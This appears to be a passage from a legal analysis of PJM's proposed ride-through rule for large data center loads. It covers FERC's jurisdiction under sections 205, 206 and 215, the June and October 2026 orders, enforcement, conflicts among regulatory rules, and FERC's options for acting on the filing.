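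Section 215 also applies in Texas, where FERC has almost no authority over transmission rates. NERC can therefore register a data center in Dallas, but a tariff like PJM's could not apply to it.

### Sections 205 and 206: the terms of transmission service

Sections 205 and 206 require the terms of interstate transmission service to be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. A utility or grid operator that proposes a change under section 205 must justify it. Under section 206, FERC or a complainant must show that the existing terms are unlawful before FERC sets new ones. FERC also has authority over practices that directly affect transmission rates.

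PJM's argument needs three premises for federal authority to reach a data center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS). First, a company must take transmission service to supply the data center. This transmission customer is usually the local utility or another power supplier, but in some states a large customer can buy delivery separately from power (unbundled service) and become the transmission customer itself. Second, PJM must be entitled to make ride-through a condition of the service. Third, the transmission customer must be able to make the site comply.

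PJM's September draft (PJM, 2026) requires a customer taking service for a computational load to "ensure that the Large Computational Load meets all the requirements". This requirement is the legally safest part of the draft because it binds a company that FERC already regulates as a transmission customer.

Other parts of the draft are more open to a jurisdictional challenge. One sentence requires each Large Computational Load to satisfy the transmission owner's limits, which puts a duty directly on the retail customer. The draft also makes compliance a condition of interconnection, and PJM's November announcement kept that wording. In a December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants, FERC asserted jurisdiction over the transmission service used to supply them but declined to settle who has jurisdiction over connecting the retail loads, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path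 for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026).

PJM has a useful precedent in wind power. In 2005 FERC used sections 205 and 206 to require large wind farms to ride through voltage dips, and it put the requirement in the standard agreement for connecting generators. Ride-through can therefore be a term of service. However, FERC clearly has jurisdiction over a wind farm because it sells power at wholesale, whereas a data center only consumes power.

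A state could also argue that PJM's theory has no limit. If FERC can condition transmission service on a data center's UPS settings, it might do the same with the motors in a factory or the air conditioners in an office tower. PJM's best answer is that its rule applies only to very large loads at transmission voltage and measures their behavior at the grid connection without prescribing equipment.

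### Which section PJM's filing invokes

PJM almost certainly filed under section 205, although it did not name the section in its announcement. Section 205 normally requires 60 days' notice, and PJM's September draft set the effective date at 61 days from filing. PJM requested an effective date of January 16, 2027, which is 61 days after November 16. In a response under section 206, by contrast, FERC would choose when any replacement terms took effect.

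FERC's June order had also "strongly" encouraged PJM to use section 205, and it required any such filing to name the section. The order gave PJM 60 days to respond and allowed a pause of up to 90 more days. Together these periods ended on Sunday, November 15, so PJM seems to have used all the time available. Five regional grid operators submitted large-load reforms to FERC around that date, according to Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*.

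Under section 205, PJM has to show that its proposal is just and reasonable. It doesn't have to show that the current tariff is unlawful, as section 206 would require, or that its proposal is the best one available. But neither section can support a ride-through duty for retail customers if that duty lies outside FERC's jurisdiction.

### What FERC decided in June

All five commissioners supported the June 18 order, and each wrote a separate concurrence. In the order's firmest holding on jurisdiction, FERC found that it has exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads, because the studies determine which network upgrades are necessary and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. FERC wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads.

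FERC also listed what states still regulate: the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell at retail, and the siting and construction of the data center. The list does not include a duty to stay connected during a fault, though a state could argue that this duty is a term of retail sale.

The order mentions ride-through only after its discussion of jurisdiction, among the operating requirements that FERC thought the tariff might need. FERC made a preliminary finding that the tariff appears unjust and unreasonable without such requirements. It was concerned that the tariff lacks rules on ride-through, ramp rates, hourly forecasts, fast monitoring equipment, and a way for PJM to disconnect a large load remotely when reliability requires it. FERC assigned these duties to the transmission customer, and that assignment supports PJM's approach.

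FERC has treated ride-through as a proper subject for a transmission tariff but has not explained in any detail why. Its finding was also preliminary, and PJM or anyone else can still contest it.

The order gives less support to the part of PJM's rule that covers existing sites. FERC said it aimed "to establish prospective reforms" without disrupting existing commercial arrangements, and asked PJM to explain how any filing would avoid such disruption. The order's definition of a large load covers only new customers. PJM's one-year deadline would change how existing sites operate, and some of them may have contracts with no ride-through clause. PJM can still propose the deadline under section 205, but it has to justify it on its own merits because FERC did not ask for it.

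### The October rejection

FERC's next major ruling on PJM and large loads was much less favorable. On August 13, PJM had filed its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal*, under which new large loads that did not bring enough generation of their own would reduce their consumption before other customers when power was scarce. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC did so because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. Troutman Energy Report presents the grounds as alternatives, saying that either the rejected proposals appeared to fall outside FERC's jurisdiction or PJM had not shown them to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

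If FERC objected to PJM imposing any duty on retail customers through their suppliers, the ride-through rule would face the same objection. That reading is hard to reconcile with FERC's concern in June that PJM had no way to disconnect large loads remotely. FERC more likely objected to the plan's subject. A rule about which retail customers lose power first in a shortage, and how they can avoid it by bringing generation, comes close to the decisions about supply and retail service that states make. A ride-through rule involves no rationing, because it requires a site to continue drawing the power it was already drawing so that voltage and frequency stay stable on an interstate network.

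The Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, which FERC cites in the June order, partly supports PJM's position. The Court upheld a federal program that paid electricity users, including retail customers, to cut their consumption. It reasoned that the program directly affected wholesale rates and that its effect on retail customers did not make it unlawful. But customers joined that program voluntarily and states could bar their customers from taking part, whereas PJM's rule is mandatory and the September draft gives states no veto.

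The discrimination objection could carry over more easily. FERC did accept PJM's general definition of a Large Load, with a 50 MW threshold, and a registry to track such loads, so it does not object to a separate category for big customers. The ride-through category is narrower because it depends on power electronics. PJM therefore has to show why a 60 MW data center needs a rule that a 60 MW paper mill does not. The two respond differently to a shallow voltage dip, which is probably reason enough, but PJM has to put the evidence in the record.

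### Fines and disconnection

NERC can act directly against a data center company once it is on the registry. Regional Entities audit registered companies, investigate events and propose penalties, which NERC files with FERC. The maximum penalty is a little over $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual fines are usually far lower, and NERC closes many minor violations without a fine. One of the largest reliability penalties was the $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay in 2009 over a 2008 blackout. Steptoe's estimate of $17.5 million for a violation that caused an event like the one in July 2024 is high, but there is precedent for a penalty of that size.

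However, because the first phase sets no ride-through limits, NERC could not fine an owner simply because a site disconnected.

PJM's rule sets limits, and its strongest sanction is that PJM and the transmission owner can refuse to connect a new data center that has not demonstrated compliance. The owner has a strong reason to comply because a data center earns nothing without power.

After that, PJM's position weakens. Suppose a data center served by Dominion is still using its old UPS settings in 2028. Under the September draft, Dominion would be the company in breach of the tariff, because it is the transmission customer. PJM could ask FERC to enforce the tariff, and FERC can impose civil penalties for violations. But PJM could hardly withdraw transmission service from a utility with millions of other customers because of one site.

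FERC raised part of this problem in June, when it wrote that PJM "may be unable to enforce ongoing operational requirements" unless the service agreements themselves set them out. PJM's September draft adds the duty to the tariff's provisions on network service, but it includes no standard terms for the service agreements and no right to disconnect a site that fails to comply. The November filing would be stronger with both.

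Without them, enforcement against an existing site depends on the utility's contract with it and on retail terms that a state commission approves. If an old contract doesn't cover ride-through, the utility may need the owner's consent or the commission's approval to change it. A state that opposed PJM's rule could slow it down considerably without winning a dispute over jurisdiction.

In March 2026, FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to have authority to reject large loads it could not serve reliably. According to RTO Insider, FERC found that the monitor had not shown the existing rules to be unlawful, but acknowledged that the complaint raised very important issues. Because the complaint concerned the supply of power and failed for lack of proof, the denial does not prevent PJM from refusing a site that fails a technical test.

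### When the rules conflict

A data center in PJM could face requirements from NERC, PJM, its transmission owner and its state. It can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest one. The table combines PJM's September draft with the conflict provisions of section 215.

| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Transmission owner is stricter than PJM | The site must meet the owner's limits |
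| Transmission owner is more lenient than PJM | The owner must raise its limits to PJM's minimum |
| NERC standard is stricter than PJM's tariff | The site must meet NERC's limits |
| NERC standard and PJM's tariff are incompatible | PJM follows its tariff until FERC orders a change and the change takes effect |
| State rule is stricter than a NERC standard | The state rule stands if it is consistent with the standard |
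| State rule and a NERC standard are incompatible | FERC decides within 90 days of a request |

Two rules are incompatible only if one sets a minimum above the other's maximum. Suppose NERC later required large sites to return to the grid over at least ten seconds, to avoid a second voltage dip, while PJM still required them to resume 90% of their earlier consumption within two seconds. No site could comply with both. Section 215 would let PJM keep following its tariff while FERC resolved the conflict, but that protection covers grid operators, not their customers. In the meantime, the data center's owner would risk a fine for following PJM's rule, and its utility would be in breach for following NERC's. PJM's draft reduces this risk by accepting a slower return where studies show reliability requires it.

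A different kind of conflict could arise if a state commission had approved a special contract allowing a data center to switch to its generators whenever voltage fell below 0.8 p.u. The contract would not excuse the utility from PJM's tariff, because a state cannot override a federal tariff on a matter within FERC's jurisdiction. The utility would have to renegotiate the contract or challenge the rule, and a challenge would again raise the question of whether FERC has jurisdiction.

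Differences between regional limits create no legal conflict, because PJM's limits do not apply in Texas and ERCOT's do not apply in Virginia. A national NERC standard would remove those differences only if it replaced the regional limits instead of setting a minimum that regions could exceed.

### What states, utilities and customers have said

Most of the dispute over jurisdiction so far has been about curtailment and the cost of new lines. When PJM first proposed a curtailment plan for large loads in 2025, the Data Center Coalition objected that it "exceeds PJM’s jurisdiction", according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM, argued that NERC's framework does not let a grid operator arrange routine load shedding for one class of customer. The October order largely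 supported the coalition's objection to that kind of plan. In Texas, where state authority was not in doubt, the coalition's main complaints about ride-through were about equipment and deadlines.

PJM was cautious about federal control a year ago. In comments on the Energy Secretary's proposal, PJM (2025) wrote that a federally regulated process for connecting large loads "warrants further exploration" and asked FERC to respect what PJM was working out with its members and the states.

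State officials have concentrated on who pays the costs of large loads. The June order cites the Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia commissions on their efforts to protect retail customers from those costs. In January 2026 the governors of all 13 PJM states met with the White House and issued six requests to PJM, on matters such as new power plants, cost allocation and load forecasts. None was about ride-through, although Virginia had already had two large load transfers. States may have little reason to fight a rule that protects their residents' service, but some might oppose it to avoid setting a precedent for federal control of retail customers.

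It is too early to judge opposition from the formal record. FERC usually allows 21 days for comments on a section 205 filing, which would run to December 7. The June order separately gives interested parties 30 days, until December 16, to answer PJM's response. An early public objection was to PJM's other November filing, the combined study process for power plants and large loads. Writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argued in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that this process would slow both new generation and customer connections. That objection does not extend to the ride-through rule, but many of the same companies would have to comply with it.

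### What FERC could do

If PJM filed under section 205 and FERC does nothing, the ride-through rule takes effect on January 16 by operation of law. FERC can delay that date by sending PJM a letter asking for more information, which usually restarts the 60-day period once PJM replies. FERC also has several other options, and Troutman Energy Report summarizes an example of each from FERC's autumn 2026 rulings.

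FERC could accept the rule on conditions, as it did on October 23 with MISO's penalties for customers that fail to cut demand when called on. Likely conditions include moving the numerical limits from PJM's manual into the tariff, or adding enforceable terms to service agreements. FERC could also accept one part and reject another, as it did on October 9. This filing divides most naturally between new and existing sites.

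FERC could also accept the rule but suspend it for up to five months while it takes written evidence. It did this on September 29 with PJM's plan to buy emergency generating capacity, and encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a better version. A five-month suspension would delay the ride-through rule until June 16, 2027. If existing sites have one year from the effective date, as PJM's announcement indicates, their deadline would move to June 2028.

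FERC has limited power to change the proposals. In *NRG Power Marketing v. FERC* (2017), a federal appeals court held that under section 205 FERC may propose only minor modifications, and needs the applicant's consent even for those. To impose a substantially different rule, FERC would have to return to section 206, where it could build on the June proceeding. It has less power over NERC's standards, which it can approve or send back but not rewrite. The statute also requires it to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

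Opponents who lose at FERC must ask it for rehearing before they can go to court. If FERC does not act within 30 days, they may treat the request as denied. Courts would decide the jurisdictional question independently, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they may not defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers.

Existing data centers would probably have to decide whether to retrofit before a court ruled on a challenge to PJM's rule. If FERC accepts the rule in mid-January 2027, opponents could take until mid-February to request rehearing, wait until mid-March for FERC to act, and have until about mid-May to file in court. Such cases commonly take a year or more. Unless FERC or a court put the rule on hold, existing data centers would have to comply by January 2028, possibly months before judges decided whether FERC could require it.
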